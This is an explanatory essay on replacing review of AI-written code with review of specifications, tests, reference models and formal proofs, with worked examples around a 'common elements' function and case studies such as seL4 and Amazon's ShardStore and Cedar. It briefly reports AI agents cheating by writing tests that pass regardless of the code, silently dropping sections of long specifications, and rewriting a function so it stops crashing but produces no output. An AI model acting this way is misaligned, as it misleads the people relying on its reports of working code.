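# Reviewing specifications and tests instead of AI-written code

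## What is read in place of the code

In traditional code review, a second programmer reads each change and looks for mistakes before it goes into use. AI models now write code faster than people can read it, so some researchers and companies propose that people instead write or approve a short statement of what the software must do. An AI model then writes the program, and a machine checks it against the statement. If the check fails, the model tries again. Once the program passes, it goes into use without anyone having to read the code.

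People who order machined parts work in much the same way. The buyer approves a drawing with dimensions and tolerances, an inspector measures the finished part, and the workshop decides how to cut the metal.

The program code that does the work is the *implementation*. A *specification* is a statement of what the implementation must do, and it is *formal* when a machine can check code against it. Specialists disagree about how widely the word "specification" applies. *Specification Engineering*, the report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues on a September 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, records that some participants reserved it for documents that describe expected behaviour, while others applied it to almost anything a project produces, including code. The participants decided to discuss the properties of specifications, such as whether they are formal or readable, instead of defining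 the term. Only the narrower sense is useful here, because the purpose of reviewing specifications is to avoid reading code.

### One function, stated three ways

A function is a named piece of a program that takes inputs and returns an output. Suppose someone wants one that takes two lists of whole numbers and returns the elements they have in common. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses this example, and it is small enough to show whole. The shortest statement about it is a *type signature*, which declares the kinds of data that go in and come out. In the Python language:

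```
def common(a: list[int], b: list[int]) -> list[int]
```

The function `common` takes two lists of integers, `a` and `b`, and returns a list of integers. A type checker rejects an implementation that returns a word or a single number, but accepts one that always returns an empty list.

Two example tests come closer to the purpose:

```
common([1, 2, 3], [2, 3, 4]) == [2, 3]
common([1, 2, 2], [2, 2, 3]) == [2]
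```

Each test pairs an input with an expected answer. The *test oracle* is the part that determines which output is right, here the list to the right of the double equals sign. The second test specifies whether a number that occurs twice in both lists should occur twice in the result, which the phrase "common elements" leaves open. In Lahiri's version, a user decides this by rejecting a test that expects `[2, 2]`.

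Two tests are still only two tests. A function that returns `[2, 3]` when the first list is `[1, 2, 3]`, and `[2]` in every other case, passes both and is useless. A *postcondition* closes that loophole, because it is a condition that the output must satisfy for every allowed input. Here is one, adapted from Lahiri, in Dafny, a programming language that comes with a program for checking proofs:

```
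ensures forall x :: x in result <==> (x in a && x in b)
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |result| ==> result[i] != result[j]
```

In English: a number is in the result exactly when it is in both lists, and no number appears in the result twice.

A machine can check an implementation against such a condition in two ways. *Testing* runs the implementation on some inputs and checks the outputs, but it can't cover every input because there are infinitely many pairs of lists. A *proof* is a chain of reasoning that shows the implementation satisfies the condition for all allowed inputs, and a program checks each step.

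Of these statements, signatures take the least effort and postconditions are the most thorough. The first test above accepts only `[2, 3]`, in that order, but the postcondition also accepts `[3, 2]`. If the person who approves the specification doesn't decide whether order matters, the model that writes the code will.

### The case for not reading

An essay on specification-driven development published by O'Reilly argues that review fairly soon takes up all the time a team saves by letting a model write code. Other people's code is harder to understand than one's own, and machine-written code is harder still. The essay cites the compiler as a precedent for not reading generated code. Compilers translate the code people write into the machine code that a processor runs, and for decades only a few specialists have needed to inspect their output.

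Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes the same comparison but requires a proof. Formal verification, which means proving that code meets a formal specification, has stayed rare because it takes so much work. Verifying the 8,700 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann expects AI models to take over this work, and he thinks it suits them unusually well. It does not matter if a model produces nonsense, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. Programmers with a specification and an accepted proof could then ignore the code, as they now ignore machine code. This was a forecast, and when he made it, a specialist still had to guide the model. He does not promise software without bugs, and he says the hard part will be knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared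 about.

*AfterVibe* (2026) goes further and treats the specification as the permanent record, from which a model can rebuild the code much as a compiler rebuilds an executable from its source.

Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*. For example, a request for a function that removes the duplicates from a list can reasonably be read in two ways. Given `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, the function could keep one copy of each number and return `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, or remove every number that occurs more than once and return `[1, 3, 4]`. A human developer would ask which was meant, or would know from the job at hand. An AI model falls back on patterns in its training data and typically writes the first version, so a user who meant the second gets code that runs and looks right but is wrong.

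A one-line specification makes the difference clear: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input. The implementation, `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, makes it clear only to someone who knows what `dict.fromkeys` does. The intent gap is as old as software, but Lahiri argues that AI widens it because the amount of code grows much faster than the amount anyone examines, and errors are harder to spot in fluent code.

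### Is the model a compiler?

*Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an essay from the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that the comparison with compilers is not exact. A compiler must change the form of a program and keep its meaning. It may rearrange a loop, but if it changes what the program does, it has a bug. A request such as "fix the authentication bug" has no settled meaning to keep.

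The essay's test case is a C function that adds one to a number. Three leading models of the time (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) all translated it into the same Python function, and none of them flagged a difference between the languages. C integers have a maximum size, and the rules of C leave undefined what happens beyond it, whereas Python integers keep growing. The example is weaker than the essay suggests, because the Python version breaks no rule of C. It is wrong only if the original programmer relied on what a particular compiler did with oversized numbers, and no translator, human or machine, could learn that from the text of either program.

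htmx's *code is cheap*, an essay from a web-programming project, lists three differences. Compilers are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and models are not. Programmers keep the source code they compile, but usually discard the prompt. And a compiler produces only machine code, while a model may produce software of any kind. The discarded prompt is easily mended, since a specification is a thing one keeps. Determinism, on which the critics lean hardest, matters less than it seems.

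Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, asked each of three models for the same small Python program up to ten times and compared how the results behaved. Differences between the programs would warn the user that the request was vague, but often there were none. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a standard set of beginners' problems, asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs all returned the largest number, but the exercise's tests accept only the largest whole number. On 10% to 16% of MBPP tasks in their original wording, depending on the model, the programs all behaved alike and were all wrong. The figure was 23% to 55% after other researchers had rewritten the tasks to make them ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The rewritten tasks were artificially vague, the functions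 were small, and the counts include any tasks that a model got wrong because they were hard. The models are also no longer the newest, but making a model's answers more consistent would not in itself make it safer.

The important difference is therefore in the input. A written standard defines what a C program means, apart from gaps such as the oversized integer, but no such standard exists for a request in English. The C compiler follows rules that preserve the program's meaning. According to O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, when a C program misbehaves, the programmer is much more likely to have misunderstood the language than to have found a fault in the compiler.

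Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, try to supply one. In their language a person writes only constraints on the output, and an AI model writes the implementation and the proof. The model must also prove that the constraints leave it no choice. Write *pre*(x) for the conditions on an input x, and *q*(x, o) for "output o satisfies the constraints on x". The proof must then show that, for all x, o₁ and o₂:

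*pre*(x) ∧ *q*(x, o₁) ∧ *q*(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂

The requirement is that no allowed input has two acceptable outputs. A companion proof shows that every allowed input has at least one. The postcondition for `common` fails this requirement because, given the lists `[1, 2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]`, it accepts either `[2, 3]` or `[3, 2]`. It passes if it also requires the result to be in ascending order.

Under this rule, the comparison with compilers holds for what a program computes. The tools that Henniger and colleagues built can handle at least small cases. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each implemented and proved all three of their test specifications, and a developer could throw either version away and generate another. The comparison fails for whatever the specification leaves out. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, Claude's optimized solver took 0.13 seconds and Astra's took 47.8, though both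 had passed every proof. A proved implementation can still leak a secret key through the time it takes to run, and a fault in the verifier would let through code that no person has looked at. Generating code from a specification is also slow compared with any compiler. Claude needed 6.3 hours, at an estimated cost of $236, to implement and prove an 81-line specification of a file compressor.

### What the practice depends on

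Other languages for verified programming, such as Dafny, let a specification leave open as much as its writer likes, and tests leave open nearly everything. Whether a person can safely approve a specification or a set of tests in place of the code depends on whether it is shorter than the code, whether it is right, and whether the check is independent of the code's author.

Length is less certain than the sales pitch suggests. The blog Haskell for all reproduces part of a specification document that sets out, in pseudocode, the starting value of individual variables, and objects that documents of this sort read like code or simply are code. Formal specifications give mixed results too. For the 81-line compressor specification, Claude's first implementation ran to 448 lines and Astra's to 72, so one of them was shorter than the statement that was meant to spare people from reading it. (It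 also crashed on the large files that the researchers used for timing, proof or no proof.)

The correctness of a specification matters a good deal but is harder to establish, because, as Lahiri points out, only the user can say what they meant. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents repairing faults in real software resolved between 94.0% and 96.2% of cases when given a correct formal specification, depending on the proof tool, and 85.0% without one. Specifications that the agents wrote themselves did not help. In the online-banking work described in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), where nobody inspected the generated code line by line, the AI sometimes silently dropped whole sections when a specification was longer than a few pages.

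A specification can also be true but leave out far too much. The Trail of Bits essay describes a case in which Vendetect, a tool that detects copied code, kept crashing for a developer. Claude rewrote a complicated core function, which stopped the crash but also stopped the tool from producing output. The crash was actually caused by two files whose names differed only in capitalisation. Claude's change would have met the specification "it no longer crashes", but it failed the project's existing tests, which checked for more.

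A check is worth little if its author makes the same mistakes as the code's author. Simon Willison, writing about the software company StrongDM, whose AI team began in July 2025 with a rule against hand-written code, notes that tests written by AI agents help only if the agents don't cheat, for instance by writing a test that passes whatever the code does. A model can also miss a bug without cheating. Zietsman (2026) planted a bug in each of five functions and had four models review each function five times without a specification. One function, which set the reserve fuel an aircraft must carry, had the times for jet and piston aircraft swapped. Claude passed it as correct in all five reviews and gave the swapped times as the official rule, while Gemini caught the error every time. Zietsman's own scenarios, written before the reviews, caught all five bugs, but he knew where the bugs were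 when he wrote them and calls the results only directional.

The same thing can happen with `common`. Suppose a model takes "common elements" to include repeats. It writes code that returns `[2, 2]` for the lists `[1, 2, 2]` and `[2, 2, 3]`, then a test that expects `[2, 2]`, and the test passes.

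## Choosing what to write down: types, tests, properties or formal specifications

The code that returned `[2, 2]` passed because its test contained the same mistake. Whoever writes the check, other errors pass because that form of check cannot express the requirement they violate. A type signature, for instance, cannot specify whether the output may contain repeats.

### What a type signature guarantees

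A type checker enforces the signature of `common` without running the program, and the reader only needs to know what the types mean. But besides the function that always returns the empty list, the checker accepts one that returns the first list unchanged and one that always returns `[42]`.

Some signatures guarantee much more, and oddly they are the vaguer ones. Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, worked out why. Take a function `r` with the signature `[a] -> [a]` in Haskell, a language whose functions have no side effects. The letter `a` stands for any type, so `r` must work on lists of numbers, names or photographs alike, and its code has no operation that it could apply to an element. All it can do is reorder, drop or repeat elements according to their positions. It cannot make up a new element or treat a 7 differently from an 8. Wadler's theorem is an equation that holds for every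 function `f` from one type to another:

```
map f (r xs) = r (map f xs)
```

Here `map f` applies `f` to each element of a list. Let `f` add one to a number, and let `r` drop the first element. Starting from `[1, 2, 3]`, both sides give `[3, 4]`. A function that drops odd numbers breaks the equation, because dropping first gives `[3]` and adding first gives `[2, 4]`. But such a function has to inspect numbers, so its signature must mention them and the theorem does not apply. Wadler tried the idea on nine general theorems that he and a colleague had used three years earlier to derive an algorithm, and five followed immediately from the types.

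Wadler proves this guarantee for a small theoretical language without unlimited recursion. In languages that allow unlimited recursion, it holds only with an extra condition on `f`. It fails in Python, because any function can check an element's type or write the element to a file.

`common` also needs something that `r` lacked, since it cannot find shared elements without comparing them. Haskell makes the comparison visible in the signature:

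```
common :: Eq a => [a] -> [a] -> [a]
```

The part before the double arrow restricts `a` to types that have an equality test. Wadler shows that the equation then holds only if `f` keeps different elements different. If `f` turns both 1 and 2 into 0, the lists `[1]` and `[2]` share nothing before `f` is applied and share 0 afterwards. The signature still guarantees that, unless the function crashes or never finishes, it returns only elements from its inputs, so it cannot return `[42]` every time. It also cannot sort its result, because it has no way to determine which of two elements is larger. A team that wants ascending order has to write a signature that includes a way to order elements. A function that always returns the empty list still passes, and so does one that returns exactly the elements the two lists do *not* share.

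Types can carry more detail than this. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on these forms, describes refinement types, which attach a condition to a type, such as "a whole number greater than zero", and dependent types, which can refer to values. A dependently typed signature for matrix multiplication can require the number of columns in the first matrix to equal the number of rows in the second, and code that breaks this rule does not compile. With enough detail in its types, a signature becomes a formal specification, and reading it takes the same training as reading any other.

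### Examples and properties

Anyone who knows what `common` is for can read `common([1, 2, 2], [2, 2, 3]) == [2]`, and a machine can check it by running the function once. Each example rules out only the programs that get that input wrong, so the choice of inputs matters a lot. Lahiri describes a tool, TiCoder, that has a model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user about those inputs. This is how the question about repeats came up. The method produces no questions when the candidates agree, as they did in Richter and Papadakis's exercise on the largest number in a mixed list.

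A property-based test replaces chosen inputs with generated ones. In Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, the rule for `common` is:

```
@given(lists(integers()), lists(integers()))
def test_common(a, b):
    result = common(a, b)
    assert set(result) == set(a) & set(b)
    assert len(result) == len(set(result))
```

In Python, `set(a) & set(b)` gives the numbers that occur in both lists, and the last line fails if the result contains a repeat. The library generates many pairs of lists and reports any pair that breaks the rule. This catches both the program with two memorized answers and the code that returns `[2, 2]`.

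Wrong code can pass a property-based test if the property is too weak. *The Specification Spectrum* illustrates this kind of testing with a sorting function whose only required property is that no element of the result be larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies that property on every input. The two example tests printed just above the property would have caught the error.

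Wrong code also passes when the generator never produces an input that exposes it. Suppose the generator picked each number at random from billions of possible values. Two short lists would almost never share a number, so the right answer would nearly always be the empty list, and the function that always returns the empty list would pass. Drawing the numbers from a small range solves this because the lists then overlap. The reader of a property-based test therefore has to understand the generator as well as the rule.

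### Conditions that run with the program

A team can also put the two `assert` lines inside `common`, just before it returns. They then act as a *runtime postcondition*, which the program checks on every call with real users' inputs. A bug goes undetected until an input triggers it. The program then stops with an error instead of returning a wrong list, and someone has to decide how to handle the error.

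The check requires no more knowledge from the reader than the property-based test does, but it takes time on every call, and for `common` it repeats most of the work. It is worthwhile where an answer is easier to check than to find, as with a Sudoku puzzle.

AI models can write such conditions too. Lahiri reports a trial on Defects4J, a set of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, in which model-written postconditions caught one bug in eight. Some of these were bugs that an older tool, which infers conditions by watching a program run, had missed. The trial dates from 2024, and the stronger of the models then available wrote clearly better conditions than the weaker ones, so newer models may catch more.

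### Reference models

Some behaviour is too involved for a few rules. A *reference model* gives the right answer outright, as a program plain enough to read:

```
def reference(a, b):
    result = []
    for x in a:
        if x in b and x not in result:
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

This program searches all of `b` for each element of `a`, which takes far too long when both lists hold a million numbers. An AI model can write a faster version, and a test harness then feeds both programs the same generated inputs and compares the outputs. This is called *differential testing*. The reader needs ordinary programming skill but doesn't need to know logic notation.

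A reference model also fixes details that nobody discussed. This one returns numbers in the order they first appear in `a`, so an implementation that returns `[3, 2]` instead of `[2, 3]` fails, although the Dafny postcondition accepts either order. The harness could accept both by comparing the outputs as sets, so the choice of comparison is part of the specification.

Amazon has published two accounts of this method. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes ShardStore, which keeps customers' data on disk for the S3 storage service. The implementation has 44,048 lines of Rust, and the reference models have 450, about 1% as many. For the component that records where each piece of data is stored, the implementation uses an elaborate tree kept partly on disk, while the reference model uses a hash table, a standard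 structure that looks up a value by its key.

The harness generates a random sequence of operations, such as storing a value, reclaiming unused disk space or restarting, and applies each one to both the model and the implementation. After every operation, the two must hold the same keys and values. Reclaiming space does nothing in the model, so if it loses data in the implementation, the two stop matching. When a sequence fails, the tool shortens it. In one case, it reduced a failing sequence from 61 operations to 6. Amazon's engineers run tens of millions of sequences before each deployment.

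These checks, together with a separate tool that tries different timings of simultaneous operations, kept 16 faults out of production. In one, a badly timed crash and an unlucky random identifier together made the system lose data it had already confirmed as saved. Two of the 16 were in the reference models, so when a model and the code behave differently, a person still has to work out which is wrong.

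The specification also includes, beyond the 450 lines, another 8,422 lines of checking code that determines which inputs to try and what counts as agreement. After a simulated disk error, for example, the harness lets the implementation return nothing but never the wrong data, and a reader who skipped the harness would miss this allowance. The models also leave out speed and running out of disk space. Bornholt and colleagues describe one bug that the checks should have caught but missed because every test used a very large cache, so the code for a cache miss hardly ever ran. An engineer found it by reading the code.

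Cedar is Amazon's language for rules about who may do what in an application. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) report in *How We Built Cedar* that its reference model has 1,673 lines and its production Rust code has 15,693. The Rust figure includes a 4,114-line parser that has no model, and without it the ratio is about seven to one. The model's central rule takes a few lines and allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. The team wrote the model in Lean, a language for programs and proofs, so they could also prove facts about it, such as that the order of the policies never affects the decision. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, which checks policies for errors before use, including an endless loop that random testing had missed.

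Random testing found 21 more bugs, ten of them by comparison with the model. Some of the ten were differences in meaning between the model and the Rust code. For example, they measured the length of a text differently, because "length" can count bytes or characters. The team decided that this feature confused people and dropped it. The other 11 bugs came from property-based tests on the Rust code alone. A typical test prints a policy as text, reads the text back in and checks that nothing has changed. This needs no model, so it suits the parser.

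Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. Three appeared only with rare inputs that the generator did not produce, three involved malformed inputs that it was not built to produce, and three were in parts of the interface that no test called. Good generators are hard to write. In the policies produced by one of Cedar's generators, 35.5% of the conditions were just "true" or "false" and tested almost nothing. Adding another generator reduced that share to 9.7%.

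Neither account concerns AI-written code, and the S3 engineers still reviewed changes by hand. The Amazon cases show that a short model can expose faults in a much longer program, including some that reviewers had overlooked, but they don't show what happens when nobody reads the program.

### Specifications that already exist

Sometimes other people have already written the tests. A *conformance suite* is a collection of tests that accompanies a published standard and is used to check implementations of it. JavaScript's suite, Test262, has tens of thousands of tests. A team that asks an AI model for a JavaScript interpreter can start from Test262, whose writers never saw the model's code and so cannot have copied its mistakes. The reviewer has to trust the suite more than understand it. Most suites consist of example tests, so wrong code passes if it fails only on inputs that the suite lacks.

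Many standards exist only as prose. Bornholt and colleagues call the POSIX standard for file systems too imprecise to base checks on, and point to SibylFS, a project that rewrote the standard as an executable model that anyone can use to test a file system.

Nobody publishes a suite for `common`, but the property-based test above checks it against a standard of this kind, since `set(a) & set(b)` runs code that millions of Python programs rely on. A team replacing an old program can use it as the reference, but the new program will inherit the old one's bugs unless someone decides which ones to drop. Teams can also build up a suite as they go. Cedar's developers saved inputs from their random tests and ran them on every change, which exposed bugs in early versions of new features.

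### Full formal specifications

The two-line Dafny postcondition for `common` is a full formal specification, because it settles, for every pair of lists, which results are acceptable. The same statement in Lean is:

```
theorem common_correct (a b : List Int) :
    (common a b).Nodup ∧ ∀ x, x ∈ common a b ↔ x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b
```

`Nodup` means "no duplicates", and the rest matches the first line of the Dafny version. Dafny's verifier looks for the proof largely by itself, and Verus does the same for Rust programs. In Lean, a person or an AI model usually writes the proof and the machine checks each step. In any of these languages, the reader has to understand "for all" and "if and only if", and notice when one is missing. Lahiri shows that changing the "if and only if" in the Dafny version to a one-way "implies" lets the empty list pass again.

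How much each line matters is clear from a C function in Wang and Sun (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*. It should return the first position at which a number `x` occurs in an array, or -1 if `x` does not occur. Its contract has three conditions on the result:

- if the result is -1, no element equals `x`;
- if the result is a position, the element there equals `x`;
- if the result is a position, no earlier element equals `x`.

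A function that always returns -1 would pass without the first condition, and one that returns the final match would pass without the last condition. Either function could have a valid proof that it meets the weakened specification.

Verifiers also fail to prove some correct code. In an example from Wang and Sun, the proof tool timed out on a version of the function that finds the right position by stepping a pointer through the array. Their system therefore has a model write the code and the contract together, in a style that the tool can handle. On three sets of programming tasks, it produced a proved program with a relevant contract in 44.5%, 80.0% and 58.7% of cases, against 5.5%, 44.3% and 6.5% for a model that got a single attempt. A check that relies partly on a language model decided whether a contract was relevant. So a team that requires a full proof will sometimes get no program,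 even for small functions.

In a few fields, tools can generate the program directly from a specification. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the prose standard for a network message format into a small special-purpose language. A verified compiler then turns this into code that reads such messages safely. The system has covered 20 standard formats. Reviewers have to learn the special language, but no one has to check the generated code separately.

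### Plain-language specification files

Many programmers now write specifications that no machine can check. In *spec-driven development*, a person or an AI agent writes plain-language documents before any code exists, and the agent then works from them. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) looked at three tools and found the term's definition "still in flux". *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes GitHub's Spec Kit, in which one command expands a request into a detailed specification, another produces a technical plan, and a third splits the plan into tasks. The agent then writes the code task by task, and a person is supposed to review each stage. Amazon's Kiro has similar stages. Tessl keeps the specification as the permanent document and regenerates the code from it.

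For `common`, such a file might contain the sentence "Return the elements that appear in both lists, without repeats." An AI model will probably follow it, but no tool can run an English sentence against a program to detect when the model doesn't. *From Prompt to Process* (2026), a comparison of these frameworks, describes Spec Kit's dependence on how the agent interprets the documents as its greatest weakness. Results vary even when the specification is precise, according to Böckeler, as cited in *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026). Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, report that agents in large projects still call functions that do not exist. They added steps that look up facts in the project and check each document against the project. Over 128 runs, the quality score that a language model gave the results rose by only 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5.

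Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public repositories, although a single automated account had produced 13,749 of those repositories. They also interviewed 21 practitioners. Most of those who used spec-driven development tools, rather than built them, read the specifications only in part or had other AI agents review them. Nearly all the interviewees checked the code mainly with tests written by agents, so the specification that a person was meant to review did not directly determine whether the code was accepted.

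Most interviewees found agents more reliable with the files, though they could not tell whether the files or better models were responsible. After months of use, one team wrote on Reddit, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". Some interviewees found that reading an agent's draft showed them what they had not yet decided. Those decisions can go into tests or a postcondition, so that a machine can check the code against them.

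### Which form for which software

The choice depends largely on how much work each form takes. Bornholt and colleagues judged full verification impractical for a storage system that was as large as ShardStore and changed constantly. They cite verified systems whose specifications and proofs were three to ten times as long as the implementation, while their own models and checks were 20% as long. Teams can also combine forms. Cedar's developers used proofs about the model, tests comparing the model with the code it covered, and round-trip properties for the parser.

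| Form | How a machine checks it | A wrong `common` that passes | Software it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type signature | Type checker, before the program runs | Always returns the empty list | All software, as a minimum; alone, only generic code that moves data around |
| Example tests | Runs chosen inputs | Returns memorized answers | Business rules where an expert can supply the right answers |
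| Property-based test | Runs generated inputs | Fails only on lists longer than any the generator makes | Parsers, file formats, data conversion |
| Runtime postcondition | Runs on every real call | Any, until a bad input arrives | Calculations that are cheap to check, where stopping is better than a wrong answer |
| Reference model | Compares two programs on generated inputs | Shares a mistake with the model | Storage, caches, permissions and other fast versions of simple behaviour |
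| Conformance suite | Runs published tests | Fails only on inputs outside the suite | Implementations of a published standard |
| Full formal specification | Proof for all allowed inputs | None, if the specification is right | Small, stable, critical parts: cryptography, network message parsers, operating-system cores |
| Plain-language file | No check | Any | Planning, and as a source for the other forms |

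## How much reading is saved

A person who approves a statement in place of the code still has to read the statement. The *compression ratio* measures the saving:

compression ratio = lines of implementation ÷ lines a person must read in its place

At a ratio of 5, a reviewer reads one line instead of five lines of code. At 1 the reviewer saves nothing, and below 1 the code would have been shorter to read.

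The ratio of program lines to postcondition lines changes easily. The reference program for `common` has five lines below the heading and its Dafny postcondition has two, so the ratio is 2.5. But the function can also be written in one line of Python, `return list(set(a) & set(b))`, which lowers the ratio to 0.5. Deleting the postcondition's second line, which forbids repeats, would double either ratio, but the code that returns `[2, 2]` would pass again.

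### The saving on code and the saving on proof

The sizes below, in thousands of lines, come from microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on the blog of Gernot Heiser, one of the researchers behind the seL4 kernel. CertiKOS is another kernel. SeKVM is a hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine, and Ironclad is a Microsoft Research project that verified security-sensitive services. Heiser criticises a paper's statistics and left two systems unnamed to spare its authors. The last two columns are ratios of his figures.

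| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Code ÷ specification | Code and proof ÷ specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 1.7 | 35 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 4.6 | 73 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 2.2 | 16 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 2.0 | 11 |
| Unnamed, smaller | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.8 | 9 |
| Unnamed, larger | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.0 | 7 |

For someone who used to review code, the saving is the length of the code divided by the length of the specification, which is between 1.7 and 4.6 for the named systems. This excludes the 165,000 lines of seL4's proof, which that reviewer would never have read. The proof exists only because the team decided to verify the kernel, and software checks it. Counting it as reading saved would raise seL4's ratio from 1.7 to 35.

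According to the post, the proof of the seL4 kernel itself took 11 person-years. People usually quote 20 person-years, but much of that time went into libraries that other projects can reuse. The 200,000 lines of proof that they also quote include proofs that tools generated.

AI models make proofs much longer. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes verifying xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, with AI agents writing most of the proof. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof development has about 1.6 million. That is 240 lines of proof for each line of code, compared with 19 for the seL4 kernel. The comparison is loose, because the xv6 proof follows individual processor instructions on several processor cores at once. Nobody has to inspect the 1.6 million lines, but a person who skips reading xv6 avoids only 6,657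 lines.

The microkerneldude post objects to comparing proof and code sizes without considering how much the specification covers, and the objection applies to the compression ratio too. Its example is a function that sorts a list. A specification that only requires ascending order is shorter than one that also requires each number to occur as often in the result as in the input. The code is the same length either way, so the weaker specification has the better ratio.

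Teams also have a reason to stop adding to a specification early. The post cites research by Matichuk and colleagues in which proof size grew with the square of the size of the statement proved, so doubling the specification would mean about four times as much proof. The research covered only proofs that people guide by hand.

### The code outside the proof

Dividing code by specification assumes that the proof covers all the code. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page by the group that built seL4, gives the kernel's size in 2009, when the team completed the first proof, as 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, a notation for individual processor instructions. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. It left out the assembly and 1,200 lines of boot code, which prepare the kernel when the machine starts. A person who wanted to rely on the proof still had to read those 1,800 lines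 as well as the specification:

9,300 ÷ (4,900 + 1,800) ≈ 1.4

That saves 2,600 lines, or 28% of the reading. The unverified lines need attention because the seL4 project reports small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, whereas it reports no functional defects in verified code since 2009.

The project has verified much more since then. In 2013, it completed a check on the machine code (Spinale 2025, *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story*). A separate set of tools proves that the compiler's output means the same as the C code covered by the main proof, so nobody has to trust the compiler (Heiser 2026). The project has also proved that the kernel stops one application from altering another's data or learning its secrets without permission, and the secrecy proof now covers 64-bit Arm processors (*seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*). A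 further proof, on RISC-V processors, covers a seL4 configuration for machines that run critical and less critical software together.

Most of this work strengthens the guarantee but doesn't reduce the amount of reading, because few reviewers would have read a compiler anyway. seL4's current list of assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, still includes about 1,200 lines of boot code and 340 lines of Arm assembly. With the 2009 figures for everything else, the ratio is still 1.4.

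The xv6 proof covers the boot code and the assembly, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorem about the finished binary file, but the reader then has to trust a formal description of the RISC-V processor and of the memory and devices around it. The organisation that maintains the RISC-V standard supplied the processor description, and the proof work exposed a bug in it.

### What the short statement leaves open

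A specification is shorter than its code partly because it leaves out how the code works, but it can also be shorter because it leaves out things the code ought to do. Klein (2009), the paper that announced the seL4 proof, gives a five-line specification of the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next. Those lines allow the scheduler to pick any thread (a running program or part of one) that is ready, or to run the idle thread, which does no work. But the kernel's actual scheduler searches lists of threads in order of priority. A more detailed specification, written in Haskell, needs about twenty lines for just part of that search.

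The five-line version leaves out priorities, so a scheduler that always picked the least important thread would satisfy it. So would one that always picked the idle thread and never ran any other, much as a function that always returns the empty list satisfies the type signature of `common`. Someone who cares about priorities has to read the Haskell version, which has 5,700 lines for the whole kernel. That makes the ratio 8,700 ÷ 5,700, or about 1.5, before adding any unverified code.

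Headline figures can also omit supporting definitions. In *IronFleet* (2015), Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues verified IronRSL, which keeps copies of a service in step across several machines, and IronKV, which spreads stored data over several machines. The main specifications, which they call easy to inspect, have 85 and 34 lines, and the implementations have 2,941 and 1,340. Counting only the main specifications would give 35 and 39 lines of implementation per line of specification.

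But the paper's own count is 1,400 lines of specification against 5,114 lines of code, including shared libraries, a ratio of 3.7. The largest part of the specification, 591 lines, describes the interface to the network and the operating system. Another 473 lines concern the guarantee that the systems eventually respond. A reader who only wants to know that they never respond wrongly could skip those lines, which would raise the ratio to 5.5. The ratio for Amazon's ShardStore also falls, from 98 if reviewers read only its reference models to 5 if they also read the checking code.

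### The larger claims of 2026

The savings proposed for AI-written software are much larger. Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, contrasts auditing 5,000 lines of generated Rust or C++ with reading a 25-line formal specification. The specification would be 200 times shorter, but the numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real program.

His worked example is a message router, which passes a message on only if its sender has permission for the message's topic. The reviewer reads 15 lines of specification instead of 350 lines of generated code and 1,200 lines of proof. Hickey labels these figures illustrative as well. They give a ratio of 23 for the code alone, or 103 if the proof counts as reading saved. The specification also relies on a shared vocabulary of 10 lines, and if the 15 do not already include it, the ratio for the code falls to 14.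 Those definitions matter to a reviewer because one of them sets where in a message the topic number is stored. If it were wrong, the router could check permission for the wrong topic and still have a valid proof.

Hickey estimates that his approach will cut the attention people spend on review by more than 90%. For a first measurement, he plans to compare lines of specification with lines of implementation and proof combined. A large difference could come almost entirely from the proof, so implementation and proof will need to be counted separately.

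He does cite a trial that measured the cost on five systems components in Rust. An AI agent that had to specify and verify its own code cost more than one that did not. It cost a little under three times as much at worst, and less than 1.4 times as much on three of the five components. The trial used one model and three runs for each condition.

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) reports an experiment with a coding agent, a program that takes a task in ordinary language and writes or changes code to carry it out. Monperrus had a model write a 926-word specification of such an agent, and Claude Code turned it into a Python program without any manual edits. He then gave that program the same specification, and it wrote a working version of itself.

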